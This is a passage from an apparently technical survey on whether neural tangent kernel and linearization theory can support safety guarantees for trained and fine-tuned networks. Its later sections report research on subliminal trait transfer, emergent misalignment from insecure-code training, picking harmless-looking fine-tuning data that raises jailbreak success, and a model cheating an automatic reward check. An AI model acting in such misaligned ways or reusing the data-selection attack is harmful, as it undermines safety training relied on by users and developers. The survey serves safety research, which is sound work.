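A developer could therefore make the second premise true by design, but the network would probably be much worse at its task. In one experiment, Chizat and colleagues generated the correct answers with a small network of three neurons. Ordinary training recovered those neurons, while lazy training fitted the training examples without finding them and made larger errors on new inputs. They also trained widened versions of two standard image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. *On the Empirical Neural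 Tangent Kernel* by Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) reports that the accuracy of these classifiers fell in the lazy regime, from 89.7 to 61.7 per cent for VGG-11 and from 91.0 to 56.7 per cent for ResNet-18.

### The accuracy of networks and their kernels

Samarin and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, LeNet and AlexNet, and their linearized versions, using ordinary training settings that didn't push the networks towards laziness. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and photographs of ten kinds of snake from the ImageNet collection. The table shows the percentage of test images that each version classified correctly.

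| Network | Dataset | Ordinary network | Linearized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | MNIST | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 42.3 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| AlexNet | snakes | 53.8 | 35.2 |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider | snakes | 57.0 | 39.2 |

The 93.2 per cent for LeNet on MNIST is only slightly better than the 92 or so that logistic regression gets on the raw pixels with no hidden layers. Widening LeNet sixtyfold nearly closed the gap on MNIST but left a gap of 13 points on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from a single run, and the snake test set has only 500 images, so a difference of a point or two there means little.

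Part of the gap may come from how Samarin and colleagues trained the linearized networks. The linearized AlexNet classified only 54.7 per cent of its own training images correctly, although it had far more parameters than it needed to fit them. Samarin and colleagues suspect that gradient descent makes almost no progress on some patterns of error in these models. Exact kernel regression doesn't have this problem, and the gaps between it and ordinary networks are smaller. Samarin and colleagues cite a comparison by Arora and colleagues in which an ordinary 21-layer convolutional network scored 83.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and its exact infinite-width kernel scored 77.1 per cent.

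Samarin and colleagues also compared the outputs of LeNet and its linearized version on individual test images. This is a stricter test than comparing accuracy, and more relevant to safety, because two classifiers with the same accuracy can still disagree about particular inputs. Both models started from the same weights and were given the same examples in the same order. At LeNet's normal width their outputs separated immediately, and in wider networks they stayed closer together.

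The largest comparison is *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* by Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), and its results are less one-sided. The standard networks had three fully connected layers of 2,048 neurons or eight convolutional layers of 512 channels. Lee and colleagues first trained them under conditions close to those the theory assumes, with squared loss and a small constant learning rate, and then changed one condition at a time.

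For fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the kernels were more accurate than the finite networks. Averaging the outputs of several networks with different initial weights closed the gap, so most of the gap came from the randomness of individual networks. Subtracting each network's initial output, which removes some of the same randomness, also made finite networks behave more like kernels. Finite convolutional networks that average over all image positions before the final layer were more accurate than the corresponding kernels, and averaging the outputs of several such networks widened the difference.

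Two common training practices, large learning rates and weight decay, broke the correspondence even in wide networks. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero during training, whereas the usual penalty in kernel regression keeps them close to their random starting values, so the two lead to different solutions. Both practices usually improved accuracy, but a developer relying on the kernel formula would have to give them up or find a theorem that covers them.

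### How the gap changes with more data

A comparison at one dataset size can mislead, because the kernel might do better than the network with few examples and worse with many. Vyas and colleagues therefore measured how fast test error falls as the number of examples n grows. Error often falls roughly as n^−β, so a larger β means that the model gains more from additional data. For a convolutional network trained to distinguish dogs from horses in realistic generated images, they found a β of 0.307, compared with 0.213 for its infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for its empirical kernel at initialization. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the empirical kernel.

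The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of channels. With a learning rate ten times lower, β was still 0.262, and with one three times higher it was 0.333. β was almost the same with 16 channels (0.276) as with 1,024 (0.279).

All these networks used the scaling rules under which they provably become kernels at infinite width, so at some width the advantage has to disappear. Vyas and colleagues saw it begin to shrink on a second task, with 1,000 training images, when they widened a five-layer network to as many as 4,096 channels. Its test error first fell and then rose towards the kernel's error. The networks were approaching the kernel, as the theorem predicts, but the most accurate ones were of intermediate width and had not yet reached it. Under these scaling rules, a developer who widened the network to make the theorem apply would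 also make it less accurate.

Vyas and colleagues don't claim that every dataset and design behaves this way. They chose tasks with two classes and small images because kernel calculations on large datasets take a lot of computation. Nobody can use these methods to run the same comparison for a large language model, because the kernel matrix has an entry for every pair of training examples and would be too large.

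### Three practical predictions of kernel theory

The experiments so far compare test errors. Wenger and colleagues found that kernel theory does not give useful predictions about optimization, uncertainty or forgetting in practical networks.

The optimization test concerned natural gradient descent, a training method that rescales each step so that different patterns of error shrink at similar rates. An earlier theorem by Zhang and colleagues guarantees that the method converges fast if two conditions hold. First, the smallest eigenvalue of the empirical kernel matrix must be above zero at initialization. Second, the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every training output with respect to every weight, must change very little within a certain distance of the initial weights. Wenger and colleagues expressed this change as a number that must not exceed 1/2.

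The first test used a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 16 data points with two coordinates each, a problem to which the theorem should apply once the network is wide enough. The eigenvalue condition held at widths of about 500 and above. The Jacobian condition failed at every width tested, up to 10 million neurons. In theory, the change in the Jacobian shrinks only as the width to the power −1/6, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes a million times as many neurons. Deeper networks were further from linear. For a ten-layer WideResNet, a practical convolutional design, on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the number was many orders of magnitude above 1/2, and adding data raised it further.

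The condition covers all weights within the given distance, including many that training would never reach, and Wenger and colleagues tested it at random points at that distance. A network can violate the condition and still train quickly, or even stay close to its kernel. But the experiment rules out using this theorem as a guarantee, even for a toy problem with 16 data points.

For uncertainty, they used bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward for that action. A common strategy is to choose the action with the highest value of

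predicted reward + γ × uncertainty

where a larger γ makes the learner explore more. Zhou and colleagues had proposed an algorithm, NeuralUCB, that takes the uncertainty from the NTK, and had proved a guarantee for it with a γ derived from kernel theory. In practice this γ quickly became so large that the learner did almost nothing but explore. On standard benchmarks it did little better than choosing at random, and widening the network from 100 to 1,024 neurons made no visible difference. A constant γ of 0.01 worked best, although one can't know the best constant in advance. Zhou and colleagues had themselves used a constant in their experiments. The guarantee and the good results therefore belonged to two different versions of the algorithm, and a safety argument could easily make the same substitution by citing a theorem for one system and test results for another.

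The third prediction was that wide networks should suffer less from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new tasks, because weights barely move in the kernel regime. Earlier experiments by Mirzadeh and colleagues seemed to confirm this. Wenger and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop from a network's best accuracy on a task to its accuracy after all the tasks. For a shallow network on rotated handwritten digits, forgetting fell steadily as width increased and the relative change in the weights approached zero, as the theory predicts.

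WideResNets gave a different result. When they were trained for five passes through the data per task, the wider ones forgot less, but mainly because they had learned less. For example, a network that drops from 60 to 50 per cent accuracy forgets less than one that drops from 90 to 70, but it is still less accurate. With fifty passes per task, the networks reached high accuracy and forgetting no longer decreased with width. The weights still moved far from their starting values.

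Wenger and colleagues limit their conclusions to architectures in current use. Their networks used the NTK scaling or, in the bandit experiments, mostly PyTorch's default settings. They didn't test μP. They argue that the kernel regime is a poor explanation when the methods do work, but they don't claim that the methods fail everywhere.

### A test on data drawn from the kernel

A more recent test, in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai and colleagues, 2025), used conditions that favored the kernel. They generated artificial data from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. Each of the 50 trials had 1,000 data points with 15 coordinates each, and two thirds of the points were used for training. The networks had 10,000 neurons per hidden layer and were trained with a small learning rate for thousands of passes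 through the data.

The root-mean-square error was 0.063 for kernel regression with the matching NTK and 0.207 for the network, more than three times as large. A second hidden layer reduced the network's error by about 7 per cent but barely changed the matching kernel's. A generic kernel unrelated to neural networks had an error of 0.104, which was closer to the networks' errors than the NTK's error was.

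The kernel predicted the data best, as expected, because the data came from it. It is more surprising that such wide networks didn't match the kernel, since the equivalence theorem doesn't depend on where the labels come from. However, the theorem requires training to converge, and the networks trained for a fixed 3,000 or 6,000 passes at a learning rate of 0.002. Some patterns of error decay very slowly under a fixed kernel, so incomplete training could account for part of the gap. The width was also 15 times the number of training examples, which is large by practical standards but far below the cube of the number of examples, about 300 million.

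Liu and colleagues' second argument is weaker. Regression with the kernel of an untrained network predicted about as well as regression with the NTK. They say this shouldn't be possible if the equivalence holds, because an untrained network has learned nothing from the data. But regression with this kernel still uses the training labels. It corresponds to training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network, and Lee and colleagues found in 2020 that it often beats the NTK on image classification. Similar errors for the two kernels are therefore compatible with the theorem.

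### How the kernel changes during training

The initial NTK doesn't depend on the labels. If one developer wants to sort photographs into cats and dogs and another wants to sort the same photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, both start with the same kernel, and in the kernel regime they also finish with it.

A finite network's kernel changes during training. Seleznova (2024), in *Analyzing Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, describes how the empirical kernel aligns with the labels, so that its values become larger for two examples of the same class than for examples of different classes. Correcting the network's output for one picture of a cat then affects its outputs for other cats more than its outputs for dogs. The kernel formula with the initial kernel does not account for this change, so it could be wrong about the kind of generalisation that a safety claim needs, such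 as whether training on some dangerous requests carries over to others.

One possible repair is to use the kernel the network has after some training. Seleznova cites evidence that the kernel changes fastest early in training, and that after this phase it performs about as well as the fully trained network. Vyas and colleagues found instead that the kernel kept improving through most of training. A kernel taken from a network trained on a fixed number of examples still gained less from additional data than the network did. Even if the repair works, such a kernel depends on one particular network and its training data and cannot be calculated from the architecture alone, so the developer would lose much of what made the infinite-width limit attractive.

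The size of the initial weights also affects how much the kernel changes. In *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020) trained fully connected networks of width 256 on 128 handwritten digits. With small initial weights, the gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers, and the kernel's overall size changed little at any depth. But networks with 20 layers mostly failed to reach a low training error, so the theory described deep networks that learned poorly. With large initial weights, the gradients grow as they pass back, and the kernel changed substantially in all but the shallowest networks. Practitioners usually choose initial weights near the border between these two cases, where the theory was a rough approximation. Seleznova and Kutyniok also report that even with small initial weights, the kernel's internal pattern changes while its overall size stays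 about the same.

*Depth-induced NTK* (2025) describes a similar choice in later attempts to apply the infinite-width kernel to deep networks, which either lost a notable amount of performance or needed impractical initialization. St-Arnaud and colleagues argue, more optimistically, that the kernel stays informative in very deep networks if depth and stopping time scale together properly. But their result is about infinitely wide networks, so it doesn't show that finite ones are closer to the limit.

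### Settings that match the theory

The theory has been accurate on small or easy problems. Jacot and colleagues found that fully connected networks of width 10,000 behaved much like the infinite-width limit on handwritten digits. In 2019 experiments with at most 256 training examples, Lee, Xiao and colleagues found that networks closely matched their linearized versions in loss, and even in individual weights and outputs. A wide convolutional network on the full CIFAR-10 also followed its linearized version for much of training. But according to Samarin and colleagues, that run seems to have stopped at a training accuracy somewhat below 80 per cent, and a gap in test accuracy was opening towards the end.

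These cases don't include the networks that most safety arguments are about, but they might include parts of a larger system. A developer could use a shallow, very wide network as the filter that scores requests, train it slowly on a modest number of examples, and compare its outputs with the kernel formula one request at a time. Close agreement would be evidence for the second premise, at least for requests like the ones in the comparison. The developer would still need a uniform bound to cover requests that an attacker had deliberately made unusual.

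All of these networks started from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and often changes them only slightly, so a linear approximation may work there even if the network's original training was never lazy.

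## Fine-tuning as a nearly linear process

Developers do much of their safety training by fine-tuning, which means training a model further after its pretraining on a huge amount of text. For example, they might train it on a few thousand sample refusals. Such a run is short compared with pretraining and usually has a small learning rate, so the weights may change only a little.

### Starting from pretrained weights

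The linear approximation uses the same formula as before, with the pretrained weights in place of the random ones. Its kernel is the empirical NTK at those weights. Unlike the infinite-width kernel, it depends on what the model learned in pretraining. It can be large for two requests that mean the same thing in different words, because the model already has features that represent their meaning. The main weakness of the kernel regime, that its features never improve, therefore matters less here.

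However, Jacot and colleagues' proof that the kernel stays constant requires random initial weights, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning. A developer has to measure how linear the run is or make further assumptions. The second premise of the safety argument now compares the fine-tuned model with its own linearized version instead of an infinitely wide model. The measurement is possible because the developer can compute both the fine-tuned model and its linearized version.

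A pretrained model that can almost do a task starts close to its target, which is also a reason to expect fine-tuning to be nearly linear. Chizat and colleagues' κ is proportional to the distance between the initial output and the target. In the θ² example, reducing that distance from 1.25 to 0.125 cuts the overshoot from 31 per cent to about 3 per cent.

### How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning

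Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) turned this intuition into a theorem in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They consider pretrained networks of growing width and assume that the task is "natural", meaning that even before fine-tuning, the pretrained model's error on every example goes to zero as the width grows. Fine-tuning then follows the model's linear approximation around its pretrained weights, and the kernel stays fixed.

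Whether a task is natural depends on how one poses it. To classify film reviews, one can attach a new output layer with random weights, but the initial error is then large at any width. One can instead add "It was" and a blank after the review, and compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". This second method, prompt-based fine-tuning, resembles the pretraining task. The assumption that a task is natural is less plausible for some safety training. If a developer wants a model to refuse a dangerous request that it currently answers, the initial error is large.

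Malladi and colleagues tested the theory with RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, on 14 classification tasks. They used 16 or 64 training examples per class, drawing five random samples for each task. The table shows the percentage of test examples that ordinary gradient descent and regression with the empirical NTK classified correctly, using 64 training examples per class.

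| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| The same, different data (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

On 12 of the 14 tasks, the kernel consistently reached at least 90 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance. Similar performance doesn't prove that fine-tuning was nearly linear, so Malladi and colleagues also tested the linearized model and measured how much the kernel changed. Eight tasks consistently passed all the tests.

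These tests were lenient. The linearized model passed if it achieved half of fine-tuning's improvement, which is a weak standard for a safety claim about individual outputs. For example, if fine-tuning raised accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent, the linearized model needed only 75 per cent. The kernel counted as fixed if its average relative change was below 2, which would allow a typical entry to almost triple. Malladi and colleagues say they set these thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

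They attribute most of the failures to bad prompts. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, and the one for MNLI and SNLI produced ungrammatical sentences with the word "Maybe". The prompt clearly matters, because on tasks where the kernel was only 3 points worse than fine-tuning with a prompt, it was up to 16 points worse with a new output layer instead. The failure on AG News had a different cause. The kernel could do the task, but fine-tuning with Adam, the optimizer most language model developers use, worked best at a learning rate too large for training to stay near the tangent.

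Adam also requires a different kernel, because it rescales the step for each weight. Malladi and colleagues derived one for the early phase of training, when Adam roughly follows the sign of each weight's gradient and ignores its size. They cite Littwin and Yang's result that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large, for example late in training. A safety argument based on the early kernel would therefore need a limit on the length of the training run.

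### Low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each large weight matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains those two instead. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a rank of 8, it trains 12,288 numbers instead of about 590,000. Malladi and colleagues proved that if full fine-tuning by gradient descent is in the kernel regime, LoRA with a large enough rank has approximately the same kernel on the training examples.

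Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, measured the gap between a LoRA model and its linearized version, again with RoBERTa-base. They added a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the pretrained weights. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, setting λ to 10 reduced the distance moved by the weights from 0.96 to 0.35. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, which measures how much they differ, fell from 0.21 to 0.14. Accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent at this strength, but fell to 75 per cent when λ was 50.

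On film reviews, the same penalty made the weights' path more than seven times shorter, but the distance between the two models' outputs fell by only 17 per cent. A weak penalty increased that distance. Small weight movements therefore do not show that a model stayed close to its linearized version. The remaining gaps are also large for a guarantee. By a standard inequality, an average divergence of 0.14 ensures only that the probability of any given output differs between the two models by at most about 0.26 on average.

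Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also proved a bound on the gap. With a penalty, the bound keeps growing, but eventually only in proportion to training time. As the penalty goes to zero, it approaches a bound that grows with the square of training time. The result applies to squared loss and to the training inputs, whereas safety claims usually concern other inputs.

### Reinforcement learning

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, including the largest in these tests. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes an answer and receives a reward if an automatic check finds it correct. For each weight, they fitted a straight line to its values over training and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. Over 70 per cent of the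 weights in their main experiment had an R² above 0.7. For ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the R² values centered on about 0.4. The log-probabilities of words in a fixed set of texts also followed nearly straight lines during reinforcement learning.

This is linearity in time, which differs from linearity in the weights. If θ moves steadily from 1 to 2, it is linear in time, but θ² is still not linear in θ. Conversely, in the kernel regime the outputs are linear in the weights, but with squared loss the errors decay exponentially over time. Since both the weights and the log-probabilities moved steadily, the experiment suggests that the outputs were roughly linear in the weights along the path training took. It doesn't test other directions or unusual texts, and an R² of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variation unexplained.

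Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noisy rewards. A wrong final answer penalises even the correct steps before it, so only frequent patterns remain after averaging, and they keep pushing the weights in the same direction. Small weight updates were not the main cause, since the average R² was above 0.7 both for weights that changed by more than 5 per cent and for the weights in a run with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times a typical value. The paper's theorem about the effect of noisy rewards assumes lazy training, and its error term grows with the distance from the initial weights, so it can't establish that a long run is lazy.

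Extrapolating the linear trends produced models about as good as those from continued training. Sometimes the extrapolated model was better, because real training eventually collapsed. This makes extrapolation useful for building a model, but a safety forecast has to predict the collapse, which the extrapolation missed.

### One step at a time

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, don't need a whole run to be linear. They apply the first-order approximation to a single step and ask how training on one answer changes the probability of another:

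change in log-probability = −η × A × K × G + an error of order η²

G is the gap between the model's current probabilities and the training target. K is the empirical NTK between the two answers at that moment, and A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probabilities. Adding up the effects over many steps requires knowing how K changes.

Ren and Sutherland tracked how likely a model was to give several kinds of answers to the same question during fine-tuning. Training on the correct answer also made rephrased versions of it more likely at first, while randomly shuffled words quickly became less likely. Answers to other questions in the training set became more likely too, even though they didn't fit the question. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is how fine-tuning can cause some hallucinations, where a model answers one question with facts or phrases from the answer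 to another.

Their most relevant finding for safety concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. After long training, both answers can become less likely. Ren and Sutherland explain this with what they call the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives three possible outputs probabilities of 70, 29 and 1 per cent, and training lowers the third with one gradient step of size 1 on the scores. The step also raises the other two scores, each in proportion to that output's current probability. The new probabilities are about 78, 21.5 and 0.2 per cent, so the second output loses about 7.5 percentage points, while the third, which the step was meant to suppress, loses about 0.8.

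DPO also raises the probability of the preferred answer. If both answers were single words after the same prompt, the upward and downward updates would together cancel the squeeze. Longer answers diverge after a few words, so the updates apply in different contexts and may not cancel it. A developer who trains a model away from a dangerous answer therefore can't assume that the lost probability goes to the safe answer in the pair. It may go to whichever answer was already most likely, which could also be dangerous.

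*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where pushing down the rejected answer makes errors grow rapidly. Single-step formulas can therefore identify the effect, but predicting its size after a long run also requires the curvature. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the step-by-step analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. Pushing down bad answers can affect good ones in GRPO too.

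### The subliminal learning theorem

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers then often named the cat as its favorite animal. They called this subliminal learning and proved a theorem that partly explains it.

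Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's training then moves its weights by a small amount d. Let J be the table of slopes of the outputs that the student will imitate, with respect to every weight. To first order, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by Jd. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where Jᵀ is the table with rows and columns swapped. The product of this movement with d is

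d·(ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. If the teacher's change d was one small gradient step on some objective, d points in a direction that improves that objective. To first order, the student's step then doesn't worsen its performance on that objective, even though the student was never trained on it.

The theorem concerns the direction of the change and gives no minimum size. Suppose the teacher's two weights moved by 0.03 and 0.04, and the student copies outputs that depend only on the first weight, with a slope of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's first weight moves by 0.003 and its second doesn't move. The student is now closer to the teacher, but hasn't acquired any behaviour that depends only on the second weight.

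The proof also covers only a single step from the shared weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls it a local statement that guarantees nothing about a whole training run, because the slopes change as the weights move. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) rewrote the argument with an empirical NTK that connects the outputs the student imitates to the outputs of interest. Over many steps, their formula has one term that always helps the transfer and two that may not, one from changes in the slopes and one from the teacher's other training examples. They expect these two to average out, but they assume this rather than prove it.

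#### Tests on handwritten digits

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests what happens over many training steps. A teacher network learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten outputs. A student with the same initial weights learned to copy only the teacher's three additional outputs, which had no assigned meaning, on images of random noise. Over 100 repetitions, the student averaged 55 per cent accuracy on real digits, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

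At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the one that would directly improve digit recognition. The gradients pointed partly in the same direction in 78 per cent of steps, but were almost perpendicular, with an average angle of about 89.6 degrees. When the researchers removed the shared part from every step, the student copied the three outputs equally well, but its digit accuracy fell to 10 per cent. The weak first-order effect was therefore responsible for the transfer. In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 75 to below 10 per cent when teacher and student started from different random weights, as expected from the theorem's assumption.

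#### Tests on language models

The evidence from language models fits the theorem less well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that in open-weight models the transfer was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. In one experiment, a Qwen model named the wolf in 9 per cent of its answers before training. After training with Qwen's usual system prompt, it named the wolf in up to 50 per cent of answers when tested with that prompt, but in no more than 13 per cent when tested with an empty one. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1.

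*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Plain gradient descent didn't produce transfer either, even when it fitted the numbers about as well as Adam did. Yet the theorem describes full fine-tuning by plain gradient descent. The gradients did carry a signal in the teacher's direction, so the theorem isn't wrong, but the signal was evidently too weak to change the model's preferences. Cloud and colleagues found the strongest effects in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public.

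The theorem is still a warning for developers who train one model on another's outputs. Even if they remove all dangerous content from the data, they can't infer that no dangerous trait will pass to a student with the same initial weights. But the theorem doesn't establish whether a noticeable amount will pass. Malladi and colleagues' result that LoRA preserves the kernel doesn't settle this either, because it covers gradient descent, whereas the traits were passed on in training that used LoRA with Adam.

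### Linear accounts of emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change behaviour broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models they had trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In the linear approximation, this happens if the gradients of the two kinds of output point in similar directions. A training step that makes insecure code more likely then also makes malicious advice more likely, even if the texts look different.

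Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for this similarity in two models that had already become misaligned. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 86.5 per cent of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4 per cent for a Qwen model (chance is 50 per cent for both).

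These figures help explain the misalignment but don't show that anyone could have predicted it, because the gradients and the harmful answers came from models that were already misaligned. There is some evidence that prediction is possible without the tangent kernel. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how misaligned a model's answers to particular questions would be from its activations on those questions before the narrow fine-tuning.

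Gradient similarity has been more useful for choosing training data. Reddy and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues, who picked 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Attacks on a model fine-tuned on these examples succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Reddy and colleagues instead removed the fifth of a 939,343-example dataset that was most similar to unsafe answers. This reduced the success rate of an automated attack by up to 22 per cent, more than filtering with a language model as judge did.

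The opposite inference, that fine-tuning is safe because its gradient is unrelated to safety, is much riskier. Suppose refusals depend only on weight b, and the first training step moves only weight a. The linear approximation then predicts no change in refusals at any time. But if the slope of the loss with respect to b depends on a, b starts to move once a has moved. If the change in a is proportional to time t, the change in b grows like t². If the harm is proportional to the square of the change in b, the harm grows like t⁴. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives this fourth-power law for the loss of safety in fine-tuning. Under this law, doubling the length of a run makes the damage 16 times as large, so a short test run can look harmless even when the full run is harmful.

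### Short runs, long runs and unlisted inputs

The linear approximation can bound a particular output if we also know how strongly that output curves as the weights change. Suppose a chatbot refuses any request with a refusal score above zero, a request for a weapon scores 0.3, and the linear approximation predicts that fine-tuning will lower that score by 0.1. If the curvature along the path is at most 10 and the weights move a distance of 0.1, the error is at most ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05. The score stays at or above 0.15, so the chatbot still refuses. If the weights move three times as far in the same direction, the predicted drop is 0.3 and the error could be as large as 0.45, so the bound no longer guarantees a refusal.

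A developer could do this for a list of important requests after a short run, although running the fine-tuned model on the same list would be easier and exact. The calculation is more useful before training, when it can help the developer decide which examples to leave out. A rough ranking of the examples is enough for that, and results from He and colleagues and from Reddy and colleagues suggest that gradients can provide one.

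A guarantee covering every request would need a bound on curvature that holds for every request, including those an attacker has not written yet. Neither paper provides such a bound, because Malladi and colleagues measured averages over test sets, and the theorem by Rahimi Afzal and colleagues covers only training inputs.

Long reinforcement learning is harder to forecast because the model writes its own training examples. The kernel formula predicts the effect of a given set of examples, but nobody has the examples for step 5,000 at step 100. If the model first finds a way to cheat on the automatic check at step 5,000 and receives a reward for it, a forecast from step 100 would not account for that reward. The developer could recompute the gradients at intervals during the run, much as Wang and colleagues periodically returned to real training between extrapolations. This monitoring might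 give some warning of a change in behaviour, but it would not provide a guarantee in advance.

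## The limits in which networks learn features

The kernel regime leaves out the change in features that ordinary training produces, so a limit theorem about a network trained from scratch needs a different limit. In 2018 several groups of theorists worked out the mean-field limit for networks with a single hidden layer. With its factor of 1/m, the output of a network of width m is the plain average of what the neurons contribute:

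f(x) = (1/m) × [a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + aₘφ(wₘ·x)]

### Neurons as a distribution

The output is an average over the neurons, so it depends only on the share of neurons with each combination of weights, not on their order. Let θ = (w, a) be the input and output weights of one neuron, and let ρ be the distribution of θ across the layer. At infinite width, ρ can be a smooth density, and the output at x is the average of aφ(w·x) over ρ.

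Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, expand the average squared error in terms of ρ:

loss = average of y² + 2 × average over neurons of V(θ) + average over pairs of neurons of U(θ, θ′)

V(θ) is minus the average product of the label y and the neuron's output, so it is low for a neuron whose output follows the labels. U(θ, θ′) is the average product of two neurons' outputs, so it is high for neurons that do the same job. Gradient descent therefore pulls each neuron towards useful weights and pushes it away from neurons that duplicate it. Up to a constant factor, every neuron moves downhill on

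Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + average over θ′ of U(θ, θ′)

and the distribution as a whole follows

rate of change of ρ = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ)

The same kind of equation describes a fluid. Neurons move continuously, and none appears or disappears. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the neurons influence each other only through the function they jointly compute, much as particles in some physical systems respond only to an average field. Mathematicians call this motion a Wasserstein gradient flow. It is steepest descent on the loss, with the distance between two distributions measured by how far the neurons must travel to turn one into the other.

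A great advantage of this description is that the loss is a convex function of ρ, so mixing two distributions never gives a loss above the average of their losses. Suppose the correct answer is 5 and two networks output 4 and 8, with squared errors of 1 and 9. A network that takes half its neurons from each outputs 6, and its squared error of 1 is below the average of 5. Convexity would rule out bad local minima if training could change ρ freely, but Mei and colleagues point out that it can't, because neurons have to move continuously. Training can get stuck when every neuron is at a flat point of Ψ, even if neurons with very different weights would reduce the loss.

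### What the convergence proofs assume

Mei and colleagues proved that a finite network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one or a few examples per step, stays close to this flow. They assume that training never uses an example twice, that the labels and the neurons' outputs are bounded, which excludes ReLU, and that V and U are smooth. With probability at least 1 − exp(−z²), the gap is then at most

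C exp(CT) × √(1/m or ε, whichever is larger) × [√(D + log(m/ε)) + z]

where ε is the step size, T is the number of steps times ε, D is the number of weights per neuron, and C is a constant that depends on the bounds in the assumptions. The gap can be in the loss or in the average over neurons of any bounded quantity that changes smoothly with the weights.

If the nonlinearity is smooth, the output at a single input is such an average, so the theorem can also cover a list of dangerous requests. For a 1 per cent chance of failure, z must rise from about 2.1 for one request to about 4.3 for a million. If each neuron has 3,000 weights, the square root next to z is already about 55, so the longer list hardly changes the bound.

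Training time is a much bigger problem. If C were 1, increasing T from 1 to 10 would loosen the bound by a factor of about 8,100. To compensate, the network would have to be about 66 million times wider, with steps smaller by the same factor. Mei and colleagues don't expect to improve on this exponential growth in general, because their setting includes unstable training.

The theorem also doesn't establish that the flow ends at a good solution. In one of their examples, a network with 800 neurons and 320-dimensional inputs reached a low loss from one scale of initial weights and a high loss from another. The limit equation predicted both outcomes. For a version of SGD with added noise and a penalty on large weights, they proved that training gets close to the lowest possible penalised loss in a time that doesn't depend on the width. But their proof suggests that this time can grow exponentially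 with D, and the width the proof requires grows exponentially with the time.

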